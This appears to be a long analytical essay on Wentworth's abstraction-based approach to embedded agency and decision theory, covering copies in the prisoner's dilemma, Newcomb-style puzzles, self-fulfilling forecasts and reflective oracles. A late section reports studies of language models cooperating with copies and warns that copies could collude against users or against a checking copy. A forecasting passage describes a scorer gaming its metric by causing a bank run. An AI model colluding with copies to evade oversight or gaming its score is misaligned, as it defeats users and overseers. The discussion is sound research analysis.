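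*E. coli* is an example of what a theory of abstraction would have to explain. The bacterium is so small that its measurements of sugar are very noisy. It tracks whether the concentration is rising or falling by adding small chemical groups to its sensor molecules and removing them. It keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, but stops, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction if the concentration is falling. The theory would have to show how to get from these steps to the description "it wants sugar and believes there is more of it this way".

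Studying real markets has corrected the theory of ideal agents. According to coherence theorems, any system that nobody can exploit through a series of trades behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, so Wentworth looked for a market's utility function. He found that economists had already proved that, in general, there isn't one.

As Wentworth explained on AXRP, a market's preferences depend on its history. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. The number of Google shares they will then trade for one Apple share depends on who became rich along the way. If the winners were people who like Apple, the market may offer two Google shares, and if not, perhaps one. A single utility function would have to give the same exchange rate whenever the total holdings were the same. The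 theorems relied on an unstated assumption that history does not matter. Wentworth regards ideal agents as a limit that real ones approach, so when real agents don't fit the mathematics of ideal ones, he concludes that the mathematics needs repair.

He has also tried to find a model of the world inside *E. coli*. He took equations that researchers had fitted to how the bacterium seeks sugar, and searched them for a very simple kind of probabilistic model, in which one hidden cause explains several observations. The search was numerically unstable because too many different models fitted. The 2023 plan concludes that obvious definitions of an agent leave out constraints that people rely on when they recognize one. Wentworth suggests one such constraint is that the variables in an agent's model should correspond to things in its environment, which is the pointers problem again. The failed search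 is good evidence that something is missing, but he is still guessing that a theory of abstraction would supply it.

The market example makes a good case for studying real agents, but bacteria and markets don't read their own source code, reason about their own reasoning or design their successors. A theory that fitted both perfectly might still not cover agents that do these things, which were the agents MIRI was worried about. Wentworth's list also includes people and AI systems, but they are much harder to study in this detail than a bacterium.

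### A thermometer for abstractions

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would reliably find the abstractions in an environment and write them down in a standard format. A thermometer is useful because, when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading cools and the other warms, whatever they are made of. If heat always flowed from red objects to blue ones, from blue to green and from green to red, no single number for each object could predict the flow. An abstraction thermometer likewise depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds in the same environment form similar concepts. If they did not, the readings would describe only the particular mind under study.

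With such a tool, researchers could run experiments on questions they now only argue about, such as whether a neural network has a concept of a tree or whether "human" is a natural abstraction. Wentworth thinks several sciences advanced quickly once they had a way to measure their subject, and he hopes the same will happen in the study of abstraction.

A measuring tool is only as good as the definition behind it, which Wentworth illustrates with an example from electronics. Engineers want to stop a secure device from leaking its internal signals by radio. If they design it so that the correlation between its radio emissions and the signals is zero, an eavesdropper may still recover the signals from more complicated statistical patterns. Making the mutual information zero instead ensures that the emissions reveal nothing about the signals, however clever the eavesdropper. Wentworth wants a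 definition of abstraction that is equally hard to get around.

The argument works well for questions about what concepts a system has and what they refer to, but less well for questions about what an agent ought to do. Even if researchers could read an AI's concepts perfectly and see that it represents Newcomb's predictor correctly, they would still have to decide whether the AI should take one box or two.

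### Bottlenecks and the order of work

Other arguments concern how to plan research in a poorly understood field. *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022) describes someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid materials instead of vacuum tubes. The theories of the day did not work, and the first plans failed. Wentworth advises working on problems that would block almost any plan. A problem that blocks many of the plans people have thought of probably also blocks the ones they haven't. In 1940, following this advice meant building prototypes quickly, finding ways to see electric fields and charge inside a material, and working out which variables to control to reproduce a strange result. This work might have pointed researchers to very pure silicon, which turned out to be crucial.

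Wentworth thinks abstraction is a bottleneck for several approaches to alignment. Researchers who want to interpret a neural network must know which parts of it to treat as concepts. Those who want an AI to learn human values run into the pointers problem. Others, such as Wei Dai, think the main obstacle is that humans are bad at philosophy, and much of philosophy consists of making concepts precise. Wentworth offers two pieces of evidence that the bottleneck is real. When he changed his mind in 2022 about which target to give an AI, his research agenda needed only minor adjustments. And by early 2022, according to that year's edition of *The Plan*, Garrabrant and the alignment theorist Paul Christiano had both arrived at roughly the same problem from different directions.

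The agreement of three researchers is some evidence, though they belong to a small field and discuss one another's work. A bigger weakness is that the argument counts only plans that Wentworth thinks could succeed. In 2025 he wrote in *The Plan* that understanding abstraction does not seem to be a bottleneck for half a dozen common approaches, which he considers doomed for other reasons. His 2023 list of such approaches includes training an AI on human feedback while fixing problems as they appear, and handing alignment research over to AI systems. He gave the first roughly a 10% chance of working. It could work because natural abstractions exist, even if nobody has a theory of them. Someone who put the chance at 60% would have much less reason to call abstraction a bottleneck.

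In the comments on his 2019 post, Wentworth also argued for studying "one-shot" agents, which take in information and act once towards a goal, before "dynamic" agents, which act repeatedly and improve over time. He accepted that alignment eventually needs a theory of dynamic agents, but did not expect significant progress on one until researchers understood the one-shot kind. For example, people could see that cats pursue goals, and work out what they want and can learn, long before anyone knew about the evolution that produced them. But he argued that a theory of processes that produce agents needs an account of what an agent is, which a theory of one-shot agents would provide.

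The cat example shows that people can understand an agent without understanding its origins, but it is weaker evidence that they can't understand the origins first. Biologists learned a great deal about how species evolve while still disagreeing about what a species is. Wentworth has applied similar reasoning to reflection, pointing out that nobody works out general relativity without first having Newtonian gravity. That is a fair point about where to start, but general relativity changed physicists' understanding of gravity, space and time as well as extending Newton's theory to harder cases. A theory of reflective agents might similarly change the basic concepts of a theory that left reflection out.

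### Needed, or nearly enough

A commenter on the 2022 edition of *The Plan* claimed that solving abstraction would also solve interpretability, value alignment and corrigibility. Wentworth's arguments support the weaker claim that agents have to abstract and that several alignment problems cannot be stated properly without an account of how they do it. To show that abstraction is nearly enough to solve these problems, one would have to give an agent all the abstraction it needs and find that little difficulty remained.

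The five-and-ten problem is already close to such a test. The agent has the complete source code of itself and its tiny world, so it doesn't have to discard information, translate concepts or work out what "five dollars" refers to. It still takes the $5 instead of the $10, and a poor summary of its world doesn't explain that mistake.

Wentworth could reply that the source code contains only a program with one output, and nothing in it corresponds to an option the program does not take. Options appear only when someone describes the program as an agent making a choice. If that description is itself an abstraction, a theory of abstraction might determine when it is legitimate and what the options are. *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020) takes this approach and proposes replacing questions about what an agent should do with questions about when it is valid to describe a system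 as maximizing something.

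## A test on decision theory: two copies of one program

In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth tries out his approach on two copies of one program. Both run in the same environment, each has full knowledge of the set-up, and the outcome depends on what both of them do. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy fits this description. Suppose the payoffs, in points, are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
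|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | agent 0, copy 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, copy 0 | 1 each |

An agent that treats its copy's choice as fixed will defect. If the copy cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3, and if the copy defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1. Under functional decision theory, the agent chooses as if it were setting the program's output wherever the program runs. Each copy then gets 3 if the program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so the agent cooperates.

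Wentworth suspected that we could reach roughly the same conclusion by asking how to describe the two copies accurately, without first adopting a rule for how agents should choose.

### Where to draw the box

Wentworth uses the term "agent abstraction" for describing a running program as something that chooses its output to maximize some objective given its input. This description keeps the program's overall behaviour and leaves out the loops, function calls and arithmetic that produce it. To decide when such a description is valid, he applies his usual criterion that the low-level details of separate parts must be unrelated once one knows the high-level summary. Distant stars meet this criterion because, once one knows each star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass, the motion of plasma in one provides almost no information about the motion of plasma in another.

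Abstracting only one of two copies of a program discards information about the other. Suppose an observer knows that the program maximizes points, but not whether it checks its options in alphabetical or reverse order, and gives each order a probability of 1/2. If the observer looks inside the first copy and finds alphabetical order, the probability that the second copy uses it too rises to 1. The summary "maximizes points" omits the order, which is still correlated between the copies, so in Wentworth's term the abstraction "leaks". To explain how a program's structure can be treated as uncertain, he suggests thinking of two organisms of the same species, where the genome of one carries information about the genome of the other.

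A box around both copies and their source code does not leak in this way, because the correlated details are all inside it. But drawing a box around all the copies of an arbitrary script does not make them an agent, because the contents still have to maximize something. If both copies cooperate, the pair can be described as a single agent that had two options, 3 points each or 1 point each, and took the better one. If both defect, no description of them as a points maximizer is valid. A description of one copy leaks, and a description of the pair is false because the pair took the worse option. So a programmer who wants a system that is a points maximizer under a valid description has to write one that cooperates. Wentworth does not state this last step, but the argument needs it to get from a criterion for descriptions to a recommendation.

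Wentworth hoped to treat every question about optimality this way. "In what situations does this perform optimally?" would become "In what situations is this agent abstraction valid?", and improving a system would mean making the abstraction valid in more situations. Researchers would fix a notion of optimality when they define the abstraction, then check whether the system fits it. This is attractive because people who disagree about embedded choice often disagree about which options to compare. Cooperation is the better of the two outcomes in which the copies act alike, but defection is better if the agent can change its own act without changing the other copy's. On Wentworth's approach, the correct position of the box would determine which comparison to make.

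### Gaps in the argument

Wentworth wrote that the argument has "huge glaring holes" and described two. One is that the payoffs depend only on what the copies output. The order in which a copy checks its options doesn't affect anyone's score, so it is unclear why an agent that wants points should care that an observer can infer one copy's order from the other copy.

Wentworth's tentative answer is that the agent should not know its own behaviour in advance, since such knowledge leads to the paradoxes of self-reference. If the agent does not know its output, the copies' shared code becomes useful because it implies that their outputs are correlated. He called this answer hand-wavy and said the approach looked promising "largely on the basis of pattern-matching". He thought a better version might define an intervention as replacing the information about what the agent outputs with other information,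 but he had not worked this out.

The other problem is that two programs can behave identically without any common origin. Suppose two teams that have never met write programs that always make the same choices by different methods. The low-level details are unrelated, so a box around each program is valid, and an agent will defect if it holds the other's act fixed. A functional decision theorist who counted the two programs as the same procedure would have them cooperate. On this point Wentworth deferred to Demski, who had argued that the theory should deal with agents whose behaviour is correlated for a reason, and need not cover agents that happen to have the same code.

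He expanded on this when a commenter asked whether two identical stars would invalidate a calculation of the sun's path. A coincidence would not, since two dice can land alike and still be independent, but a systematic correlation would. If the abstraction is valid, an astronomer can go from one star's low-level data to its summary, then to a second star's summary, then to the second star's details, and get the same predictions as by going directly from one star's details to the other's. The abstraction would fail if flares on one star helped to predict flares on the other even when the astronomer knew both summaries.

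Demski's restriction rules out accidental twins, but many twins match for a reason. Two teams preparing for the same tournament may arrive at the same strategy because it wins, and their code may still have no matching details. Conversely, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects may use the same mathematics library, so their details are highly correlated even though their choices are unrelated. A leak is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two programs' choices to be linked, and the criterion would have to be narrowed to the details that affect the choice.

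One commenter objected to the whole direction of the argument. Standard expected-utility theory starts from "you", a chooser who faces several options, and so does the five-and-ten problem, which puts you in a room with two bills on the table. The commenter saw the task as showing how such a first-person problem can be compatible with physics, and thought this might be impossible if physics only describes the world from outside. Wentworth replied that he had been trying to get rid of this first-person element. He wanted a third-person interpretation of probability, and planned to ground utility maximization in selection processes such as evolution. Selection can explain why a system behaves as a maximizer, but someone who is still deciding needs a set of options, and a third-person description of a deterministic program contains only the act it will perform.

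Another commenter argued that Wentworth could not keep logical uncertainty out. The commenter said that people often model a human as an agent while knowing low-level facts that contradict the model, and that deliberately forgetting those facts is part of what lets them plan and consider alternatives. Wentworth replied that in most abstraction, as in statistical mechanics, people have a summary and lack the rest of the data. Someone who hears "there's a tree over there" is in this position, and someone who runs a Python script usually has no idea what the transistors are doing. He also denied that the low-level facts contradict the abstraction, because each abstraction is valid for a certain set of questions and the facts that seem to conflict with it concern other questions.

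That reply works for trees and scripts, but the copies know the whole set-up, including their source code. They are uncertain only about what follows from that code, which is what logical uncertainty means. The commenter has the stronger argument as long as solving Wentworth's first problem requires an agent that doesn't know what its own code will output.

### Copies that usually match

Real copies are seldom perfect. Suppose the copy's act matches the agent's with probability p, whichever act the agent chooses. The expected payoff given cooperation is 3p, because the agent gets 3 if the acts match and nothing if they don't. The expected payoff given defection is 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperation is better when 3p exceeds 5 − 4p, which means p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At p = 0.9, the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. At p = 0.6, it is 1.8 for cooperating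 and 2.6 for defecting.

Wentworth's post does not discuss such cases, and his criterion does not give a threshold. Taken strictly, it rules out a box around one copy whenever the two are correlated at all, whether p is 0.6 or 0.9. But a box around both is not exactly valid either, because the copies sometimes act differently and so are not a single agent with a single output.

Mutual information, one measure of how badly the abstraction leaks, is not enough to determine whether to cooperate. If each copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the mutual information between their choices (the amount that one reveals about the other) is about 0.53 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.14 bits at p = 5/7. But it is also 0.53 bits at p = 0.1, where the copy nearly always does the opposite and cooperating is much worse than defecting. Mutual information also ignores payoffs. If a lone defector gets 10 points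 instead of 5, the threshold for cooperating rises from 5/7 to 5/6. At p = 0.8, cooperation is therefore better under the original payoffs but worse under the new ones, though the correlation between the copies is the same.

Wentworth defines validity relative to a class of questions, so he could reply that a leak matters only if it changes the answer to "which act earns more?" At p = 0.8 it does, because defecting earns more if the copy's act is held fixed, but the conditional expectations favour cooperating by 2.4 to 1.8. Those expectations treat the agent's own act as evidence about what its copy does, which a causal decision theorist rejects. So with this repair, the test gives a definite answer only by assuming one side of the dispute it was supposed to replace.

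The 5/7 threshold depends on what the other player does when the copies don't match. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told language models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma and examined their reasoning. The models that treated similarity as the probability of a matching act most often assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 3p on average and defecting always earns 1, so the threshold for cooperating falls to 1/3. In a few examples, models assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what they did, which gives 5/7. At p = 0.5, an agent would cooperate under the first assumption and defect under the second. To choose between the assumptions, it needs to know what makes copies diverge, such as random errors or different training. A good theory of abstraction might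 well help with that.

Kundu and colleagues also propose a formal rule for such cases, based on the probability b that if the agent changed its strategy, the other player would change its own in the same way. At b = 0, the rule gives the Nash equilibrium of ordinary game theory, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. At b = 1, it gives the best outcome players can reach by all using the same strategy. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma they tested, everyone cooperating is the only equilibrium once b exceeds 1/2. For values of b between 0 and 1, some games have no equilibrium of this kind.

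### Newcomb's problem, five-and-ten and counterfactual mugging

Wentworth applied his method only to copies. Applying it to the other famous puzzles requires adding steps he did not take, so the results are guesses about where his approach leads.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's code. Her simulation is then a second copy of the program, and a boundary around the agent alone leaks. A boundary around both copies contains one output that determines both the prediction and the choice, so the method recommends taking one box. If she instead uses cruder evidence, such as the agent's taste in books, the result depends on how much of that evidence the summary of the agent includes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time raises the same difficulty as an imperfect copy.

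The method does better on the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. If the summary of the smoker includes what the smoker enjoys, the other details of how the smoker decides give an observer no further information about the lesion. A box around the smoker alone is therefore valid, and someone who likes smoking should smoke. So the criterion can distinguish a predictor's model of an agent from a common cause, which any theory that recommends both smoking and taking one box in Newcomb's problem has to do.

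The five-and-ten problem has no second copy, so nothing leaks. The method does identify what went wrong. The program takes the $5, so the description "its output maximizes money" is false. To show this, an observer has to know that the program would have received $10 if it had taken the ten, which it never does. The observer can find this out with what Wentworth calls an intervention, replacing the program's actual output with "take the ten" and working out what happens in the rest of the small world.

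This lets an observer grade the program, but the program itself has to make the choice, and its misleading proof comes from reasoning about its own code. Someone would still have to design an agent that deletes the right information about itself and doesn't derive it again. With copies, someone must also decide how much to delete, which raises the original disagreement again. If the agent deletes only its own output, it will defect, and if it also deletes its copy's, it will cooperate.

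Counterfactual mugging is the least promising of the three. The coin has landed tails and Omega asks for $100. Omega needs to predict the agent only if the coin lands heads, so in the actual world there may be no second copy to put in the box. We could extend the box to include the heads outcome that didn't happen. Paying is then the better policy if the agent ignores the result of the toss, but it just loses $100 if the agent takes the result into account. The test can't settle which calculation to use, because that doesn't depend on whether the low-level details of two systems are independent.

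A variant of this puzzle makes a better case for Wentworth. It replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a certain digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, Omega has to simulate an agent that falsely believes it is even, and that agent might work out the digit. Omega would therefore need to tamper with only the part of the computation that checks the digit. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, an essay on the assumptions behind functional decision theory, quotes a 2023 draft report in which Martín Soto found no principled way to single out that part. A theory of abstraction is meant to identify which piece of a low-level process corresponds to a high-level variable, so it seems to be a prerequisite here, though it wouldn't determine whether the agent should pay.

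### What remains after an accurate description

Even if researchers filled these holes and could work out where the valid boxes lie in any physical system, someone facing Newcomb's problem could accept all their results and still take both boxes. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, states the principle behind the simplest argument for doing so: an agent should not choose an act if it knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. Taking one box always leaves $1,000 behind. The principle is about what an agent ought to do, and it doesn't conflict with any description of how the agent and the predictor are related. Ahmed argues that whatever supports the principle for single choices also supports a version for sequences of choices, and the commentary grants that causal decision theory appears to violate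 some attractive principles about sequences. This is evidence against two-boxing, but it comes from an argument about rationality, not from a theory of abstraction.

Much of the dispute is about the difference between a good disposition and a good act. *On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates it with Stormy, who has learned of an indiscretion by Donald and considers blackmailing him. If she does, Donald is better off paying than letting the story come out, but she wouldn't blackmail him if she knew that he would refuse regardless. Philosophers have traditionally concluded that being irrational can be advantageous, while functional decision theorists conclude that refusing is rational.

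*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* gives a sharper version of the example, in which someone blackmails an AI the moment it comes into existence, before it can commit to anything. Nearly everyone agrees that it would have been good to build the AI to refuse blackmail. The essay argues that refusing now makes sense only under a further assumption about reality, for example that the AI might be inside the blackmailer's prediction, and that refusing would keep the predicted world from being real. It treats such assumptions sympathetically but says their defenders should state them openly. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the same recommendations less exotically, as cooperation with one's past self. A theory of abstraction might clarify what it means for an agent to be "inside" a prediction, but it wouldn't establish that anyone owes cooperation to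 a past self.

Someone designing an AI can avoid part of this problem. The designer acts before the predictor does, so the design can influence the prediction, and even a causal decision theorist has reason to build an AI that takes one box. For the designer, which program leads to good results is a fairly ordinary question, and Wentworth's third-person approach suits it. But the designer still has to decide how the AI should treat predictions that others have already made and similar AIs that other people built.

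Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has become less confident that this line of work was a clear advance. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists seven problems and writes that he is not sure the approach is "even on the right track". As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the seven problems, and most were wide open.

Abstraction bears directly on two of the seven problems. Updateless decision theory assumes an agent that can read its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, which makes its correlations with other agents well-defined mathematical problems. Humans can't do this, and Dai asks how they should reason about such correlations. An account of when two minds count as the same at a high level would be a large part of an answer. He also asks how to define what would follow if a computation had a different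 output, and whether those definitions lead to sensible decisions. Abstraction might supply candidate definitions, as it does in the five-and-ten problem, but checking whether they lead to sensible decisions requires a standard for good decisions.

Two others are at least partly about values. Many people care especially about themselves, rather than about anyone who fits a certain description. Such values are unstable under reflection, because a person about to be copied may care equally about both future copies, but each copy will later favour itself. Updateless decision theory assumes that agents have no such values, but humans seem to have them, and Dai asks what to do about that. The theory also treats disagreements about how to reason when one might be any of several copies as differences in preference. Dai doubts that this is right and asks where the preferences would come from.

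The remaining three concern strategy. Agents may race to commit to demands before they have thought about what others will do, and Dai notes that they can do so in the order of reasoning as well as in ordinary time. He finds game theory among updateless agents more confusing in general than anything causal agents face. His most concrete example is a large population of updateless agents that contains a few causal ones, whom nobody can identify. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, in random pairs. Suppose 10% are causal and always defect, the rest cooperate, and the payoffs are as before. The updateless agents average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 points, and the causal agents average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

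A defender of updateless reasoning can point out that the causal agents profit only because others misidentify them. Even so, a causal agent in this population has no reason to change, which weakens the argument that every sensible agent would eventually adopt the updateless theory. Wentworth's method can describe the situation correctly, with one box around all the updateless agents and separate boxes around the others, but no one can work out from that description which kind of agent to be.

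### Language models and their copies

This might still have no practical importance if Wentworth's doubts about philosophical objections also apply to decision-theory puzzles. Language models make it possible to check, because many run as agents, and Kundu and colleagues point out that the agents on both sides of an interaction often use the same model or closely related ones.

Current models understand the puzzles very well. DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about predictors and copies, has 407 questions with right answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 about a model's own attitudes. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the 407 correctly. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the results. Epoch leaves the 130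 attitude questions out of the score because they have no objectively correct answers. A model can therefore know almost everything about what the theories imply, but there is still no agreed answer about which one to follow.

The attitudes are also hard to measure. In one example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent behave more in line with causal decision theory, and the question is whether the assistant must warn its user. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the causal answer, though someone who rejects causal decision theory could easily give the same answer.

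*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, found that seven leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. When the million dollars was reduced to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. With that prize, taking one box has the higher conditional expected value only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek assumed 99% and concluded that two boxes were worth more. Grok 4 made the same calculation, getting about $990 for one box and $1,010 for two, but still took one, which shows that models can agree on the expected values and choose differently. The test asked each model only once or a few times, so the individual answers may not be stable.

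Kundu and colleagues ran a more careful experiment. They put nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, with ten trials at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, but never at 100%. The models' reasoning referred mainly to their own payoffs and seldom to the welfare of both players, so those that cooperated seem to have done so mostly because they thought it was in their own interest.

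These differences would matter whenever such agents meet, and they are hard to blame on bad abstractions, since every model received the same summary. In another part of the experiment, the models made mistakes that a theory of abstraction could help to correct. The researchers told five of the models that the similarity score came from a particular test. Whether the test covered moral dilemmas, scientific knowledge or sequences of random coin tosses made little difference to the models' choices. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognized that agreement on random sequences means nothing, and even they sometimes cooperated when that score was 100%. When models judged similarity for themselves by reading each other's reasoning, they rated themselves as much more alike than their answers to a hard science exam warranted. They needed a way to tell whether a resemblance extends to the current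 choice, and Wentworth's question about which details are correlated is a good place to start.

Knowing that the other player is a copy can also do harm. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had models play games against themselves. The knowledge helped in games where both players do well by making the same choice, because two copies tend to settle on the same obvious option. It hurt in games where they needed to choose differently, because identical reasoning gives them no way to decide who does what. Wentworth had already suggested in his post that an agent may want to randomize to make its own details independent of its copy's, which would address this problem.

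Even where copies can cooperate, people may not want them to. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users or third parties. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, it does not want the two to act as a single agent with a shared interest in passing the check. A good theory of abstraction might let the company detect this, but the company would still have to decide how the copies should reason about each other and find a way to train them to do it.

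## The objection that self-reference must be in the theory from the start

Wentworth's test on two copies ran into trouble because each copy could work out its own output. In 2019 Demski had raised a more general form of this problem in the comments on *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*. Wentworth wanted to explain ordinary maps first, and expected the result to show how to judge maps that affect what they describe. Demski thought this might work if researchers paid very close attention to what felt right or wrong. But he expected problems of self-reference to put many more constraints on the theory, which would give researchers much more guidance. Researchers who set self-reference aside can make tempting simplifications that they may have to undo later.

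### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel to work each morning by road A or road B. If x of them take road A, that road takes 10 + x/100 minutes and road B takes 15 + (1000 − x)/100 minutes. An app publishes a forecast of both times, and every driver believes it and picks the faster road. If the app forecasts that A will be faster, they all take A, which then takes 20 minutes while the empty road B takes 15. If it forecasts that B will be faster, they all take B, which then takes 25 minutes while A takes 10, so the forecast is wrong either way. A forecast can come true only if it gives the same time for both roads, which requires x = 750 and 17.5 minutes on each.

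When the times are equal, drivers have no reason to prefer either road, so something else has to send three-quarters of them to A. Wentworth suggested randomization. If the app recommends A to each driver with probability 3/4, then on most days the number on A will be within about 14 of 750, and the forecast will be off by less than ten seconds. His approach does well here because only one forecast meets the ordinary standard for a map, that its predictions should come true, even though the forecast affects the traffic.

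But Demski pointed out that much of a map's value can come from its effects on the world, not just its accuracy. The average journey is shortest, at about 17.2 minutes instead of 17.5, when 625 drivers take A. But A then takes 16.25 minutes and B takes 18.75, so if the app publishes those times, drivers will switch from B to A.

Accuracy gives even less guidance about a bank run. Suppose a bank will fail if many depositors withdraw their money at once. If a trusted forecaster predicts failure, depositors rush to withdraw and the bank fails. If the forecaster predicts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either prediction would make itself true, so the forecaster cannot use accuracy to choose between them.

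It can even favour the worse one. Suppose the bank has a 2% chance of failing if depositors stay calm, but is certain to fail if there is a run. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for survival). An honest forecast of 2% has an expected penalty of 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. A forecast of certain failure has a penalty of zero, because it causes the run that makes it true. A forecaster that minimised only its expected penalty would therefore predict failure and start the run. Demski warned about catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecies and problems like "wireheading", in which a system gets a high score by interfering with what the score measures.

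Wentworth could reply that publishing a forecast is an action. The forecaster can privately predict what would follow each announcement, judge those predictions by their accuracy, and then choose the one with the better consequences. This solves the problem as long as only the announcement affects the bank, but not when the belief itself has an effect. A climber may be able to make a difficult jump only if she expects to make it. Confidence and doubt would then both be accurate, and she has no separate announcement to choose. An embedded agent is often in her position, because what it expects to do can influence what it does.

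### What kind of thing a belief is

Demski worried most that self-reference might change what sort of thing a belief is. Ordinarily, a statement is true or false, and a probability expresses uncertainty about which. But a program can obtain a prediction of its own output and then output the opposite, so no ordinary method can correctly predict every program.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this contradiction with an imaginary device called an oracle. A program queries the oracle with a description of some program M and a number p, to find out whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

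A contrary program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may answer at random in that case, so there is no contradiction.

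Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents that use such an oracle to choose the best action play a Nash equilibrium against each other, and that every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it. In the bank example, all the depositors stay under one reflective oracle and all withdraw under another. The theory allows both outcomes and does not determine which one occurs.

Demski found this use of probability workable but not obviously right. A 3/4 chance of rain expresses ignorance about the weather. The traffic app's recommendations use 3/4 because any other number would change the traffic and make the forecast false. Demski suggested that the two numbers might express fundamentally different things that happen to obey the same mathematics. He added that self-reference might change what an abstraction is in the same way.

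Wentworth agreed that Demski had identified the right problem but was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He thought the field lacked an interpretation of probability that covered both kinds of randomness. He granted that such an interpretation might involve more than a match between map and territory, which would greatly widen the search.

His reason for optimism was a puzzle about forgetting. Someone rolls two dice, sees the result, and wants to forget everything about the sum while remembering as much else as possible. Remembering the difference between the dice doesn't work, because a difference of 2 rules out a sum of 12. The best method is to generate a random pair of dice for each of the other ten possible sums, then remember only that the true pair is one of these eleven, with each pair weighted by how likely its sum was before the roll. Here an agent has to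 randomize its own beliefs to throw information away, even though no self-reference is involved. This suggests that a theory of abstraction would have to deal with deliberate randomness anyway. But Demski doubted that this is the same kind of randomness as in the traffic forecast, and the puzzle doesn't show that it is.

### Learning over time or choosing once

The two also pictured agents differently. Wentworth imagined the universe as a giant circuit and his one-shot agent as a finite piece of it. Demski thought an agent was more like a flow through a fluid. He called Wentworth's picture "static" and his own "dynamic".

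In the traffic example, the calculation above finds the one stable division of drivers but doesn't show whether they ever reach it. If every driver takes whichever road was faster the day before, all 1,000 switch back and forth between A and B forever. If only 10 drivers change roads for each minute of difference, the gap between the number on A and 750 shrinks by a fifth every day. The equilibrium is the same in both cases, but the drivers settle into it only in the second. In the bank example, which has two equilibria, the depositors' habits and recent experience may determine which one occurs. A theory of learning could predict that outcome, though it would not show which outcome a forecaster ought to bring about.

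Demski also argued that an agent with limited computing power can't be expected to get any particular decision right, because it may not yet have worked out what its information implies or learned how to act on it. A theory can reasonably require only that the agent improves over time. He objected to the smoking lesion problem for a related reason, because it puts the agent in a situation without explaining how it got there. He doubted that agents ever arise without some learning process, such as evolution. He also thought a catastrophe caused by AI would be a failure of robust delegation more than of decision theory or world-models, so he did not want to leave robust delegation until later.

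Wentworth said Demski had largely convinced him that these issues were important, but he still wanted to start with one-shot agents, just as people had understood cats before they understood evolution. Demski thought the cat example overstated the case. Cats don't get everything right on the first try, and Wentworth himself had compared the decision-making of a single-celled organism to gradient descent, a step-by-step method of improvement, rather than to maximizing expected utility. Demski also expected the easier discoveries to be in the dynamic picture, because researchers had studied the static one much more.

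Demski also conceded that theories of learning often guarantee good behaviour only in the long run, without addressing what an agent should do in a limited time. For that reason he had sometimes called learning the easy version of the problem and one-shot rationality the hard one. He did not think Wentworth was making a mistake by studying abstraction in the static setting, and told him to continue if he was making progress.

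If Demski is right about which version is easier, Wentworth's main reason for his order is weaker. An agent that must choose well once, with limited time to think, has a harder task than one that can learn from its mistakes. But an agent cannot learn from a mistake that destroys it or the people who built it. Safety therefore eventually requires guarantees about single decisions, which theories of long-run learning do not usually provide.

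### Whether MIRI was already studying agency in general

The argument resumed in 2021, when Garrabrant commented on *The Plan*. Wentworth expected to make faster progress than MIRI had because he thought MIRI had mostly asked slightly wrong questions. Garrabrant replied that much of MIRI had always been studying agency in general. Its researchers had used agents that search for proofs because such agents were possible to prove things about, and he saw the researchers' willingness to study something so unlike a real agent as a sign that they did not care what agents were made of. He also recalled that *Embedded Agency* had not mentioned AI before it was edited.

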